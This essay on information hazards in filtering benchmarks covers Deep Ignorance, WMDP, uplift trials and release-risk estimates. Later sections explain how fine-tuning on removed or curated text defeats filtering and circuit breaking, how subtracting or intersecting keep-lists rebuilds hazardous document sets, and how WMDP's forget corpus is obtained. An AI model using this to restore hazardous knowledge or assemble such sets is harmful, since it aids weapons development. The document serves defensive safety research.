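# Information hazards in publishing benchmarks for filtering hazardous pretraining knowledge

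## What a filtering benchmark publishes and why that can be hazardous

A language model gains most of its factual knowledge in pretraining, the first and longest stage of its training. The developer gathers hundreds of millions of documents, mostly web pages, and splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The training program then adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, so that it predicts each next token a little better. A model trained on enough chemistry textbooks can learn to answer chemistry questions this way. Later stages turn the model into an assistant and train it to refuse some requests, but they leave most of its knowledge intact.

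Pretraining data filtering removes documents that carry dangerous knowledge, such as text useful for making biological weapons, before a model trains on them. The method matters most for open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and alter. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2026) notes that several hundred steps of further training, or fewer, consistently undo the safeguards that developers add after pretraining. The paper's filtered models resisted 10,000 steps of further training on about 300 million tokens of text related to biological threats. However, they could still use the missing facts when the question came with a passage that contained them.

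One filter might discard every document that contains suspicious terms, while another might judge each document as a whole. The only direct way to compare them is to train a model on what each leaves behind, keeping everything else about the training the same, and then test the models. If the training differed, a low score on hazardous knowledge could come from a smaller model or a shorter run. In a filtering benchmark, all entrants therefore start from the same corpus pool, a fixed collection of documents, and choose only what to remove. The recipe fixes the model's design and size, the number of training tokens, the training settings and the final tests.

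### A worked example

*Deep Ignorance* has the parts that a filtering benchmark needs, although it was a research project rather than a contest. EleutherAI, an open research group, produced it with the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford. EleutherAI's model card for the baseline model, *deep-ignorance-unfiltered*, lists a pool of 409,935,485 documents drawn from DCLM, an English-language web corpus. Each fully trained model has 6.9 billion parameters and was trained on 550 billion tokens, about 500 billion from that pool and the last 50 billion from a mixture richer in scientific and instructional text. Filtering makes the corpus slightly smaller, so the filtered models trained on some text twice to reach the same total. All other settings were identical, so the researchers can attribute a difference in scores to the filter.

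The filter has two stages. The first flags every document that contains at least two terms from a blocklist. About 92% of the pool is not flagged and passes without further checks. In the second stage, a small trained model called a hazard classifier scores how likely each flagged document is to contain the unwanted knowledge, and the filter removes those that score above a threshold. A version called the strong filter skips the second stage and removes every flagged document.

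O'Brien and colleagues measured the filters' effect with multiple-choice questions on proxy knowledge, which is less dangerous knowledge that tends to be present or absent together with the hazardous kind. In one format, they showed the model all four possible answers together; in the other, they had it rate each answer separately so that it could not compare them. Guessing would score about 25% in either format. The general average covers four standard tests, one each for factual knowledge, physical common sense, text comprehension and everyday inference.

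| Filter | Proxy test, answers shown | Proxy test, answers rated separately | Proxy average | General average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42.97% | 36.34% | 39.66% | 56.05% |
| Both stages, lenient threshold | 38.02% | 29.37% | 33.70% | 55.83% |
| Both stages, strict threshold | 35.25% | 25.74% | 30.50% | 57.37% |
| Blocklist alone (strong filter) | 35.37% | 24.44% | 29.90% | 55.53% |

The strong filter closed two thirds of the gap between the unfiltered model and guessing, and lowered general ability by half a point. The resulting model scored at chance when it rated each answer separately, but ten points above chance when it saw all four together. The scores alone are not enough to tell whether some knowledge survived or the model is simply good at eliminating wrong options. Small differences in the last column are weak evidence, because there is only one trained model per setting.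 The strict two-stage filter appears to have improved general ability, but nearly all of that gain comes from a single test, in which the model predicts the last word of a passage.

The lenient row is the most useful for anyone designing a filter. The lenient filter removed 0.94% of the pretraining documents, against 8.42% for the strong filter, and still produced about three fifths of the drop in the proxy average. A developer could not have known this without training both models. O'Brien and colleagues estimate that one training run takes about 3.14 × 10²² arithmetic operations, and that building and running the full two-stage filter takes 0.83% of that. Nearly all the compute needed to compare filters therefore goes to training, and every additional filter requires another run. This is a good reason for research groups to share a pool, a recipe and a baseline.

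### Why researchers want an open comparison

Most public information about filtering comes from developers' descriptions of their own models. O'Brien and colleagues surveyed these descriptions in 2025 and found that several leading developers mentioned filtering harmful text out of their pretraining data, but none gave precise details of what they removed, how they removed it, how much they removed, or how they evaluated the result.

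A more recent case includes numbers, but they are hard to use. In October 2026 the Beijing company Moonshot AI introduced an open-weight model called Kimi K3.1 Pro. Baptista (2026), in *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*, reported for Reuters that Moonshot had removed cyber-related data from the training corpus and from the practice tasks used in reinforcement learning, where a model is rewarded for success, while retaining general coding skills. The model scored 81.0% on the company's internal test of finding and exploiting software flaws, while a similar version without the cuts scored 90.5%. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reports that the previous model, Kimi K3, scored 33.3%. Removing the data thus cancelled about a sixth of the gain from the new training.

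The filtering may have had so little effect because it came too late. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as a post-trained version of Kimi K3, so it presumably kept whatever K3 had learned about hacking in its original pretraining. Maier's (2026) commentary on that post, *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, places the removals in reinforcement learning and in mid-training, a phase between pretraining and the final stages. The filter may also have missed a good deal, or general coding skill may carry over to hacking whatever is removed. These explanations would call for quite different remedies, and an outsider cannot tell which of them applies.

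Anyone can now test the released model, since its weights are available from Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3.1-Pro* download page. NIST, the US standards agency, scored the earlier Kimi K3 at 32% on a different test, ExploitBench. But testing the released model gives only the score after filtering. To reproduce the filter's measured effect, an outsider would also need the unfiltered model and Moonshot's test. Maier welcomes the comparison with and without filtering as a rarity, and points out that outsiders cannot check how the model compares with closed ones on an internal benchmark. There is still an obvious case for keeping the test and the unfiltered model private, because the test consists of tasks in attacking recently disclosed flaws in real software, and the unfiltered model is better at them.

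Published experiments are also hard to compare when they use different training recipes. In 2025, Maini et al. and Li et al. trained models on data filtered for toxic and otherwise harmful text, and both found that these models were sometimes easier to manipulate with adversarial prompts than unfiltered models. *Deep Ignorance* seems to have found the opposite. O'Brien et al. speculate, plausibly, that filtering works on precise knowledge, which a model can get only from a small share of documents, and fails on general tendencies such as rudeness or willingness to help with a harmful request. But the other two experiments used smaller models as well as a different kind of text, and a shared recipe would remove at least the difference in model size.

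### What an organiser could publish

An organiser running a fully open filtering benchmark could publish all of the following, and entrants have a legitimate use for each item.

- The corpus pool is the raw material, without which an entrant has nothing to filter.
- Hazard labels mark individual documents as containing the knowledge to be removed, and an entrant needs them to train a filter and count its mistakes.
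- Keep-lists record which documents each filter left in the pool, so that an entrant can rebuild a rival's training corpus and see where two filters disagree.
- A trained hazard classifier gives an entrant a working filter to improve on, without the expense of having experts label thousands of documents.
- A blocklist makes a cheap first pass possible over a pool too large for an entrant to run a classifier on every document.
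- Capability tests measure whether the trained model has the hazardous knowledge or skill, which an entrant cannot infer from the number of documents removed.
- Answer keys let an entrant score those tests at home and find out quickly whether a change to the filter helped.
- Trained models let an entrant try to put the knowledge back, for instance by further training on hazardous text, without paying for pretraining first.
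- Scores tell an entrant how far earlier filters got and how much general ability they gave up.

Hazard labels may also take the form of a forget corpus, a collection of documents chosen because they contain knowledge the model should lack. *Deep Ignorance* derived its blocklist from a forget corpus of 24,453 scientific papers and used the same papers as the core of its classifier's training data. The items on the list are not independent, because someone can use the labels to build a classifier or run a classifier over any public corpus to produce labels.

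### Information hazards

The usual name for this problem comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Information Hazards* (2011), which defines an information hazard as a risk that arises from spreading, or potentially spreading, true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. Because the information has to be true, a careful hazard label is more hazardous than a careless one. Because potential spread counts, a file of labels on the organiser's server already poses a risk, since it may leak.

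Bostrom divides information hazards into many types, three of which apply here. A data hazard comes from specific content, and his examples include the blueprint for a thermonuclear weapon. Documents in a forget corpus can be data hazards, and so can the answers to a sufficiently detailed capability test. With an idea hazard, the general idea is enough to create a risk. A test may carry an idea hazard even if its answers are withheld. If experts wrote questions about the steps they consider hardest, readers could learn from the questions which steps those are.

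The third type, the attention hazard, is the most specific to filtering. It arises when someone draws attention to potent ideas or data, even if these are already known. Labelling a corpus pool of public web pages can add to the danger, even though none of the pages were secret, because the labels show which of the 410 million documents were judged to matter. A specialist who could find the same papers in an afternoon gains almost nothing from this, but it may be the missing part for a novice who cannot tell an important paper from an irrelevant one.

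A benchmark is more useful when its labels separate dangerous methods from the ordinary research around them, because the organiser can then count both the hazardous documents that a filter missed and the harmless ones that it removed. But an attacker could use the same labels to find the dangerous documents. An attacker would learn nothing from labels that marked all of biology as hazardous, but the benchmark would then give its highest score to a filter that deleted every biology textbook.

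Keep-lists carry this risk even if the organiser publishes no labels, because anyone who has the pool can subtract a keep-list from it to obtain the documents the filter removed. In *Deep Ignorance*, the strong filter's removed set would contain roughly 34.5 million pretraining documents. It would be a poor guide to hazardous material, since much of it is probably harmless text that contains words the filter looks for. The lenient two-stage filter removed about 3.9 million. As filters improve, the removed set should shrink towards only the hazardous documents, so the winning entry in a successful contest would also be the most useful one to steal. O'Brien and colleagues chose not to release their filtered data, even though they worked only with proxy knowledge from datasets that were already public.

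## Estimating how much a release would help an attacker

Withholding the filtered data hardly hindered O'Brien and colleagues, because their project had no outside entrants. It would hinder an open contest more, so the organiser needs to estimate how much each artefact would help an attacker. Uplift here means how much the artefact increases a person's chance of causing harm. AI safety researchers usually use the word more narrowly, for an increase in human capability that results from access to AI, according to *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026). A benchmark release may instead give the attacker a list of documents, and the attacker probably already has a capable AI model.

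### A formula for the estimate

The organiser starts by naming the possible actors, since a single estimate can't cover both a lone novice and a state weapons programme. In *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, Zhang (2026) proposes that developers describe each actor by six attributes before they test a model: technical sophistication, prior knowledge of the field, organisational capacity, infrastructure, money and time horizon. Zhang designed the scheme for open-weight models, but it also suits a benchmark because the organiser has to state what each actor lacks, and hazard labels may supply missing knowledge but not a laboratory.

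The baseline is everything the actor can already get from papers, search engines and current AI models. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) treats a model's added risk as minimal if the model only replicates what is cheap and accessible elsewhere. It also warns that most evaluations still don't systematically compare models against such a baseline.

The organiser then asks what the artefact adds, multiplies by the likely harm, and subtracts the harm that better filters would prevent:

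R = Σₐ Nₐ × (qₐ − pₐ) × Dₐ − B

- R is the net expected harm from the release over a chosen period, such as ten years.
- The subscript a stands for one kind of actor, and Σₐ means that the organiser adds up the results for all kinds.
- Nₐ is the number of attempts that actors of this kind will make in the period.
- pₐ is the chance that one attempt succeeds with public sources and current AI alone.
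- qₐ is the chance that it succeeds if the actor has the artefact as well, so qₐ − pₐ is the uplift.
- Dₐ is the harm from one successful attempt, for instance in deaths.
- B is the harm that the release would prevent, because researchers would use the artefact to build better filters and developers would adopt them.

A negative R favours release. The formula treats the number of attempts as fixed. If the release would lead new people to try, the organiser should add their attempts with a pₐ of zero, because they would not have tried without the release.

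Every number in the following example is invented. An organiser is deciding whether to publish a set of hazard labels and considers the next ten years.

| Actor | Attempts | Chance without labels | Chance with labels | Deaths per success | Added expected deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lone novice | 200 | 0.010% | 0.012% | 1,000 | 4 |
| Trained group | 10 | 1.00% | 1.05% | 10,000 | 50 |
| State programme | 2 | 30% | 30% | 10,000 | 0 |

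Suppose also that the labels have a 20% chance of leading to a better filter that developers adopt, and that this filter would prevent 150 deaths. B is then 30, and R is 54 − 30 = 24 expected deaths, so the organiser should not give the labels to everyone. The organiser could instead give them only to vetted researchers. If that removed nine tenths of the added harm and kept 70% of the benefit, R would be 5.4 − 21 = −15.6, which is better than either publishing the labels or keeping them secret.

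Almost all of the added harm comes from the trained groups, and a small change in that row reverses the answer. If the labels raised the trained groups' chance of success to 1.02% instead of 1.05%, R would fall to −6. No experiment could distinguish these cases, because at the usual 5% significance and 80% power, a trial would need more than 600,000 groups in each arm to detect even a rise from 1.00% to 1.05%. The formula is still worth filling in, because two reviewers who disagree about a release can use it to find which number they disagree about.

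### Replacement cost

An organiser who cannot measure qₐ can sometimes use the cost of rebuilding the artefact to set an upper limit on it. An artefact that would cost C to rebuild helps an attacker no more than C in cash would, because the attacker could spend the cash on rebuilding the artefact or on something more useful.

*The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) presents the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark, a public set of 3,668 multiple-choice questions on proxy knowledge that cost more than $200,000 to develop. An extra $200,000 would make no difference to a state weapons programme, so the rule that an artefact helps an attacker no more than a gift of its development cost puts the uplift to a state from any artefact of that cost close to zero. For a poor attacker, the same ceiling is too high to be useful. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation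 in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial for Amazon in which most participants played a lone attacker with $7,500. A gift of $200,000 would raise that budget to almost 28 times its size. The ceiling also falls over time, particularly for labelled corpora, as AI models take over work that experts used to do.

The rule fails for some attackers because they cannot buy the artefact at any price. A novice may be unable to judge which papers matter, and hiring a specialist to judge them could expose the plot. Lewis, Millett and colleagues (2018) make a similar distinction in *Information Hazards in Biotechnology*. They argue that a fact that is easy to rediscover can circulate widely if the likely attackers are few and sophisticated, since they probably know it already. But publicising it can be risky if there are many unsophisticated attackers, because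 many of them would never have found it.

An attacker may also not know that the artefact is worth rebuilding. Lewis and colleagues recall that American concern about bioterrorism prompted al-Qaeda to start its own biological programme. The group could have thought of the idea without any effort, so an estimate based on that effort would have missed the effect of hearing it from a worried enemy. An organiser can therefore rely on the effort needed to rebuild an artefact as a measure of uplift for actors who have both the skill and a reason to rebuild it, but has to estimate the uplift directly for everyone else.

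To estimate directly how much a release would help an attacker, Lewis and colleagues advise looking for the hardest missing piece. Suppose an attack has four independent steps, three with a 10% chance of success and one with a 90% chance. The whole attack succeeds 0.09% of the time. A release that made the easy step certain to succeed would raise this only to 0.10%, while one that made a hard step certain would raise it to 0.90%. So a large corpus of introductory material may be less hazardous than a single test question about a step that people usually fail.

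### Collections of public facts

Li and colleagues chose not to build a dataset of sensitive information, on the grounds that it would increase the capabilities of malicious actors. In support, they cite the paper by Lewis and colleagues and Esvelt's *Inoculating science against potential pandemics and information hazards* (2018).

Esvelt was writing after a team had assembled horsepox, a relative of smallpox, in the laboratory and published its methods. He points out that anyone familiar with synthetic biology already knew this was possible, but most other people were unlikely to make the connection until news articles spelled it out. He argues that citations add to the problem too, because each link to an already public hazard makes dangerous details a little easier for everyone to find. One link may seem nearly harmless, so individual authors have little reason to hold back. He calls this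 a tragedy of the commons, and deliberately omits references from the paragraph where he describes such material. On this view, a forget corpus of only public papers is still what Bostrom calls an attention hazard.

The obvious reply is that public facts give an attacker nothing new, because the attacker can already look them up. Li and colleagues use this argument to defend some of the riskier subjects in their published questions, saying that a low-skilled actor can readily find most of that knowledge through routine online sources. Lewis and colleagues partly support it, since their first test for a high-risk piece of information is whether it provides a significant capacity for harm beyond what is already widely available.

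Neither cited work measures how much a collection helps an attacker, so they support the claim with reasoning rather than data. The reasoning is sound but limited. Each fact in a collection may already be public, as the reply argues, but the selection was not. A selection helps an attacker more when it is harder to make. A list of standard textbooks would help very little, whereas a list of the few dozen papers that experts consider most dangerous could save a novice months.

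B should also include the harm done by secrecy. Lewis and colleagues describe a research team that reported a new type of botulinum toxin in 2013. The team believed that existing antitoxins did not work against it and withheld its genetic sequence, which left few other groups able to work on a treatment. When other laboratories later received samples, their results contradicted the claim about antitoxins. Secret hazard labels could hide similar mistakes, and entrants would then work to match the mistaken labels.

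### What trials with people have measured

Human uplift trials come closest to measuring qₐ − pₐ. Most compare people who have an AI model with people who have only the internet. In an early study by RAND, an American research organisation, 15 teams planned a biological attack, some with a language model from summer 2023. Gupta and colleagues report that the viability of the plans did not differ significantly (p = 0.64, meaning that chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about 64% of the time), but a comparison of 15 teams could have detected only a very large effect. Both this study and one that OpenAI published in 2024 tested planning or information retrieval on paper, with models that are now several generations old.

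In the summer of 2025, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues randomly assigned 153 novices to work in a laboratory, with or without AI, on tasks that together model the production of a virus (*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, 2026). The participants had eight weeks and no human guidance. Four of the 77 with access to leading AI models (5.2%) completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with five of the 76 who had only the internet (6.6%).

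This is weak evidence that AI made no difference. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 40% with AI and 19% without, but so few participants succeeded that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. The AI group was ahead at 21 of 22 intermediate steps. Pooling all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by 1.4 (95% range 0.74 to 2.62). A modest benefit is therefore more likely than none, and a very large one is unlikely for the models of that time.

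The effect is much clearer when the work is done on a computer. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave 57 novices problems from eight sets of biology tasks relevant to biosecurity, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Accuracy rose from about 5% with the internet alone to over 17% with AI. The paper describes this as 4.16 times more accurate, and the review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) repeats the figure, but it is an odds ratio. Accuracy rose to about three and a half times its original level. An organiser using the formula needs the two percentages, because qₐ − pₐ is a difference between probabilities.

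Developers run trials of this kind before releasing a model. Anthropic's very small 2025 trial of Claude Opus 4 produced a 2.53-fold gain in the scores of written plans, according to Gupta and colleagues, and contributed to the company's decision to apply stricter safeguards. Amazon ran a far larger trial, in which 527 non-experts wrote attack plans in the chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear domains. Experts graded the plans without knowing which participants had used the model. Gupta and colleagues counted a gain as material only if it was statistically significant and covered at least a tenth of the scoring scale, both for new plans and for revisions of old ones. Only the radiological domain met that standard. Yet the experts rated between 19% and 69% of the sampled assistance as expert-level or better, depending on the domain. A model can evidently give expert answers without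 making its user much more dangerous, which is a reason not to treat a capability test score as a measure of uplift.

The newest trial is in Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026). Twenty people without a scientific education had five hours to write a plan for reconstructing a historical pandemic virus, ten using the company's open-weight model Beam and ten using Kimi K3. The median score was zero in both groups. The means were 0.4 for Beam and 6.6 for Kimi K3, and one participant who scored 56 accounted for about 85% of the Kimi total. Reflection AI concludes that neither model offers material uplift to novices, but the trial cannot support that conclusion because it had no group with only the internet. It can only suggest that Beam is no more helpful to novices than Kimi K3. The zero medians shouldn't reassure us much either, because expected harm depends on the average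 chance of success across all attempts, and one capable participant in ten greatly affects that average.

Reflection AI's scoring guide is a useful precedent for benchmark organisers. It leaves out several key indicators to keep the guide from becoming an information hazard, even though the omissions make its measurement less complete.

None of these trials compared people given labels, a forget corpus or test questions with people denied them, but the trials do permit some inferences about documents. In the laboratory trial, 71 of the 76 people who could use the whole public internet failed to complete the core sequence, so access to documents was not enough for most of them. Both groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource, ahead of any AI model, probably because video shows manual technique better than text does. A released corpus would not teach that technique.

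However, one result from Zhang, Knight and colleagues suggests that a good selection of documents can be very useful. In one of the eight task sets, the researchers gave every participant the key published paper. The AI group lost its advantage, averaging 0.534 against 0.582 for the group without AI. The researchers suspect that the paper had turned a search problem into a reading problem. If so, chatbots may help novices largely by finding the right source, and a list of hazardous documents could do the same. The evidence is weak because there was no comparison group without the paper, and mistakes in the task instructions and refusals by some models affected this task set. An organiser could test the idea safely by asking novices to find obscure but harmless papers in the corpus pool and giving labels to only half of the novices.

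### Attackers who already have the documents

*Deep Ignorance* argued that a language model would probably add little for an attacker who already had a search tool, because the attacker could use the tool directly. In autumn 2026 its first author, Kyle O'Brien, withdrew that judgement. He now thinks he generalised too much from the chatbots of summer 2025. Although he can already write code, he still gets a great deal of help from AI agents that run his experiments day and night. He also thinks the paper was too optimistic about filtering, because an attacker can train an open-weight model further on the missing material or supply the material with the question.

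O'Brien's evidence is his own experience with programming, which involves no laboratory work, so it can't be used to estimate a number for biology. It does undermine the assumption that documents and AI are substitutes. A novice might get nothing from reading a forget corpus of scientific papers alone, but a good deal if an agent could read it for them. The organiser should therefore estimate both pₐ and qₐ for an attacker who uses the best AI available to them, and revise the estimates when better models appear.

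By the same reasoning, people with some training deserve more weight in the estimate. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* suggests that users with basic university-level biology may benefit more than novices, because they can ask more precise questions and judge the answers. Most trials recruit novices, so their results may underestimate the benefit to these users. Hong and colleagues found no sign that prior experience in biology changed the effect of AI, but 84% of their participants were near the bottom of the experience scale.

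B also needs correcting, because publishing the forget corpus gives attackers the material that defeats the filter. But an attacker whose agent can search the literature well has less need of anyone's labels. In the invented example, if agents double the trained groups' uplift to 0.10 percentage points and attackers who get round the filter halve B, R rises from 24 to 89. If agents instead make the labels nearly redundant and cut that uplift to 0.01 points, R falls to −1, even with B halved. Better AI can therefore raise or lower R, depending on whether the artefact contains something an agent could not have found itself.

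### When several groups could publish

With so much uncertainty, careful organisers will sometimes get the sign of R wrong, and the danger grows with the number of organisers. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, consider several well-meaning agents who can each take a step that affects everyone. If each acts on its own judgement, someone will take the step more often than is best, because one overly optimistic agent is enough.

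Suppose five research groups hold similar hazard labels, publishing them would do more harm than good, and each group has a 20% chance of wrongly concluding the opposite. If their errors are independent, the chance that at least one group publishes is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%. With ten groups it is 89%. Real groups read the same papers and tend to make the same mistakes, so the true figure would be lower, though still above the 20% for a single group.

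If the five groups instead agreed to follow the majority, the chance of a mistaken release would fall to about 6%. Requiring unanimity would reduce it almost to zero, but would often block beneficial releases. If publishing were beneficial and each group had an 80% chance of recognizing this, all five would agree only 33% of the time, whereas a majority would agree 94% of the time. Letting any one group block a release can therefore do as much damage as letting any one group go ahead.

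Bostrom and colleagues favour a principle of conformity, under which each group defers to some extent to the others. A critical essay, *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, notes that they concede the historical record does not clearly support this principle. Another, *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed*, argues that people are wrong to treat the curse as a flaw in collective action that affects all agents. A group that knows about the other four can demand stronger evidence before it publishes. If each of the five did this and cut its chance of error from 20% to 4%, the chance of a mistaken release would be about 18%, close to the 20% for one group acting alone. But a group can make this correction only if it knows how many others hold the same material, so before publishing, an organiser should ask other groups, directly or through a review board, whether they hold it.

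## Releasing labelled documents and filtered corpora

An attacker who obtained a benchmark's hazard labels could use the labelled documents as a reading list or as training data. A long reading list is of limited use to a person. The biology forget corpus of the WMDP benchmark holds 24,453 papers, and reading them at an hour each would take about twelve years of full-time work. A person needs a ranking, so classifier scores would help more than yes-or-no labels. A key linking each test question to its source paper would help even more, but Li and colleagues have not published one. An AI agent has less need of a ranking because the whole corpus is only about 150 million tokens.

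The other use is a fine-tuning attack, in which the attacker downloads a filtered model and trains it further on hazardous text to give it the missing knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues expect good text to become the bottleneck for this attack. Anyone who can run 100 steps of further training almost certainly has the chips, code and skill to run thousands more at little extra cost, but collecting suitable documents could cost tens of thousands of dollars and require significant expert input. A public forget corpus would spare the attacker that expense, although O'Brien and colleagues say nobody yet understands well how the effort put into such a dataset relates to its effect on a model.

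An attacker could also combine the two uses. Filtered models can still use a passage supplied with the question. In a test with 1,000 questions based on abstracts from the forget corpus, O'Brien and colleagues prevented this by adding circuit breaking, a later training stage that scrambles a model's internal activity when it processes hazardous text. But none of the defences held when the researchers both trained the model further and supplied the abstract. A released forget corpus would give an attacker the material for both steps.

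### How to obtain WMDP's biology forget corpus

Li and colleagues assembled the corpus from PubMed, a public index of biomedical papers, and included the papers that experts had used to write WMDP's biology questions. The corpus is mainly for testing unlearning, which tries to remove knowledge from a model after training. A companion set of 66,360 general biology papers represents knowledge the model should keep.

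The companion set has been public since 2024, but researchers at first had to request the forget corpus. An early copy of the project's instructions on Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, links to a request form run by SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation that helped to build WMDP. Applicants must give their name, institutions and collaborators, and academic applicants must also name their principal investigator. They agree not to share the corpus with anyone outside their list of collaborators without explicit permission. The form includes an instruction to email if the data has not arrived within 24 hours, so any checks are presumably brief.

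The corpus now has a page on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models and datasets. A later copy of the instructions on Ecosyste.ms links to that page and no longer mentions the form. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), which led the project, lists the corpus in its *WMDP Benchmark* collection, with about 24,500 entries and a last update on 29 May 2025. Hugging Face lets a dataset's owner require users to accept conditions before downloading, but the listing does not show whether this corpus has any. An organiser who wants to build on the corpus should ask CAIS or SecureBio whether the ban on sharing it still applies.

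### Curated papers and removed documents as attack data

A removed set consists of the documents a filter flagged, and filters make many more mistakes than the experts who choose documents for a forget corpus like WMDP's. In an appendix to *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien and colleagues compared the two kinds of corpus as training data for a fine-tuning attack.

They took the removed documents from the final training mixture, the one richer in scientific text. Their two-stage filter had removed about 4.4 million documents from it. They selected the 80,000 with the highest hazard scores (just under 2%), which should contain more of the relevant knowledge than a random sample would. They then fine-tuned all the parameters of the unfiltered baseline and a filtered model on 150 million tokens of these documents. For comparison, they fine-tuned the same two models on 150 million tokens of WMDP's papers.

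The papers produced higher scores on the proxy test in both formats, with an especially large gap when the model rated each answer separately. The filtered model still remained resistant to both attacks. O'Brien and colleagues conclude that even high-scoring removed documents may contain too little relevant information to be as effective as the curated papers at an equal number of tokens.

The comparison probably exaggerates the advantage of curation in general. WMDP's experts wrote the test questions from papers in this corpus, so the curated training text included sources of the answers. A test on other hazardous knowledge might show a smaller gap. WMDP's papers were also longer, averaging more than 6,000 tokens, while the 80,000 removed documents averaged fewer than 1,900. Many of the removed documents were probably abstracts, like the two academic examples that O'Brien and colleagues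 print, and an abstract leaves out most of a paper's methods.

Even so, the result is a good reason to guard a curated set more closely than a removed set of the same size. But a removed set is usually far larger, and O'Brien and colleagues warn that the gap would probably close for an attacker who had everything the filter removed from pretraining.

The strong filter in *Deep Ignorance* removed 34.5 million documents. At the main pool's average of roughly 1,200 tokens per document, that comes to 42 billion tokens, 280 times as many as in the experiment. The true figure may be higher, since long documents are more likely to contain two blocklist terms. Training on all of this text once would take about 8% of the computation for a full training run, or about nine hours on the 128 H100 chips the project used. The attacker would then have given the filtered model nearly all the text the filter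 had withheld, and most of the protection would probably be lost. The attack would be pointless against *Deep Ignorance*, because anyone can download the unfiltered baseline, but it matters for a benchmark whose organiser keeps the unfiltered model private.

### What *Deep Ignorance* released

O'Brien and colleagues published a collection on Hugging Face with 18 trained models, including the baseline, models from several filters and versions with circuit breaking. The collection also contains the main pool and the 89 million documents of the final mixture, both unfiltered. For testing, it includes two reworked versions of WMDP's biology questions and a set of general questions that familiarises models with the format.

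O'Brien and colleagues withheld their dataset of filtered pretraining data "in an abundance of caution" and blacked out the parts of their published prompts that contained information about biological threats. "Filtered pretraining data" could mean the documents the filter kept or those it removed. The ambiguity makes no difference because the unfiltered pools are public, so anyone with one set could work out the other.

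### Recovering the removed set by subtraction

Let P be the pool, K the documents that a filter keeps and R the documents that it removes. Every document in the pool is in either K or R, so

R = P \ K

where the backslash means "everything in P that is not in K".

An attacker can carry out the subtraction by computing a hash, a short fingerprint of a document's text, for every document in P and K, then listing the documents whose hashes occur only in P. At 16 bytes each, the hashes for the whole pool take up 6.6 gigabytes, which fits in the memory of a good laptop. Publishing hashes of the kept documents instead of their text does not prevent this, because the attacker can hash the public pool and compare.

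An organiser could instead publish K and keep P private. A filtered corpus alone is fairly safe, since a good filter has removed most of the hazardous text. However, entrants need P to filter it. Keeping P private would also fail if P came from a public corpus such as DCLM, because an attacker could subtract K from that corpus instead. If P were only part of DCLM, the result would contain some extra documents, but it would still include all of R.

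A small sample of the kept documents reveals much less. WMDP's companion set, for example, leaves out the forget corpus but also nearly all of PubMed, so a paper's absence from it is almost no evidence that the paper is in the forget corpus. An organiser could similarly publish a few thousand kept documents to show what a filter lets through. However, entrants could not rebuild a rival's training corpus from so small a sample, and a sample of several million documents might be enough to train a classifier that imitates the filter.

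### Combining several keep-lists

A contest produces many keep-lists, and an attacker can compare them. Suppose 1% of the documents in a pool are hazardous, and each filter removes 98% of those and 8% of the harmless documents. These numbers are invented but close to those of the strong filter, which removed 8.42% of its pool. Its blocklist caught about 98% of the hazardous documents in the researchers' test sets.

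Let h be the hazardous share of the pool, r the share of hazardous documents that each filter removes and f the share of harmless documents that it removes. If the filters err independently, the hazardous share of the documents that all k filters remove is

h × rᵏ / (h × rᵏ + (1 − h) × fᵏ)

For one filter this is 0.0098 / (0.0098 + 0.0792), or 11%. Each filter has only an 8% chance of removing a harmless document, so few harmless documents are removed by all three. The table applies the formula to a pool of 410 million documents.

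| Removed sets compared | Hazardous documents in all of them | Harmless documents in all of them | Hazardous share |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 4.0 million | 32.5 million | 11% |
| Two | 3.9 million | 2.6 million | 60% |
| Three | 3.9 million | 0.2 million | 95% |

An attacker can therefore use three mediocre filters to get a list of hazardous documents almost as free of harmless ones as a list from an excellent filter, while losing only about 4% of the hazardous documents that a single filter catches. An organiser who judged each keep-list separately would miss this, because almost 90% of the documents in each removed set are harmless.

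Real filters would produce a less accurate overlap, because they tend to make the same mistakes. O'Brien and colleagues found that ordinary writing about COVID-19 was a common source of false positives. Their two-stage filter removed a news story about oil prices and an encyclopedia article about a basketball tournament that the pandemic had interrupted. Another filter trained on the same labels might well remove both.

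If the three filters have a tenth of their false positives in common and the rest are independent, the overlap contains 3.4 million harmless documents instead of 0.2 million, and the hazardous share falls from 95% to 53%. If they have half in common, the share falls to 19%. If the filters agreed about every document, the second and third lists would add no information, and the share would stay at 11%.

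Counting on this would be unwise. An attacker can probably recognise a large group of shared mistakes, such as business news about the pandemic, and discard it with a simple topic search. Contests also encourage entrants to try different methods, which makes their mistakes less alike. Before publishing another keep-list, the organiser should measure its overlap with those already public and use a private labelled sample to estimate how much of the overlap is hazardous.

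Publishing several keep-lists from a single filter reveals a rough ranking of documents by hazard, even if the lists contain no scores. If an entrant publishes keep-lists for a lenient and a strict threshold, the documents missing from both are the ones with the highest hazard scores.

### The cost of rebuilding each artefact

The case for withholding an artefact also depends on how easily an attacker could make another. Li and colleagues report that WMDP's questions cost more than $200,000, but O'Brien and colleagues apply that figure to the datasets and questions together. Neither paper gives a separate cost for the forget corpus, which would be hard to isolate because experts found many of the papers in it while writing the questions.

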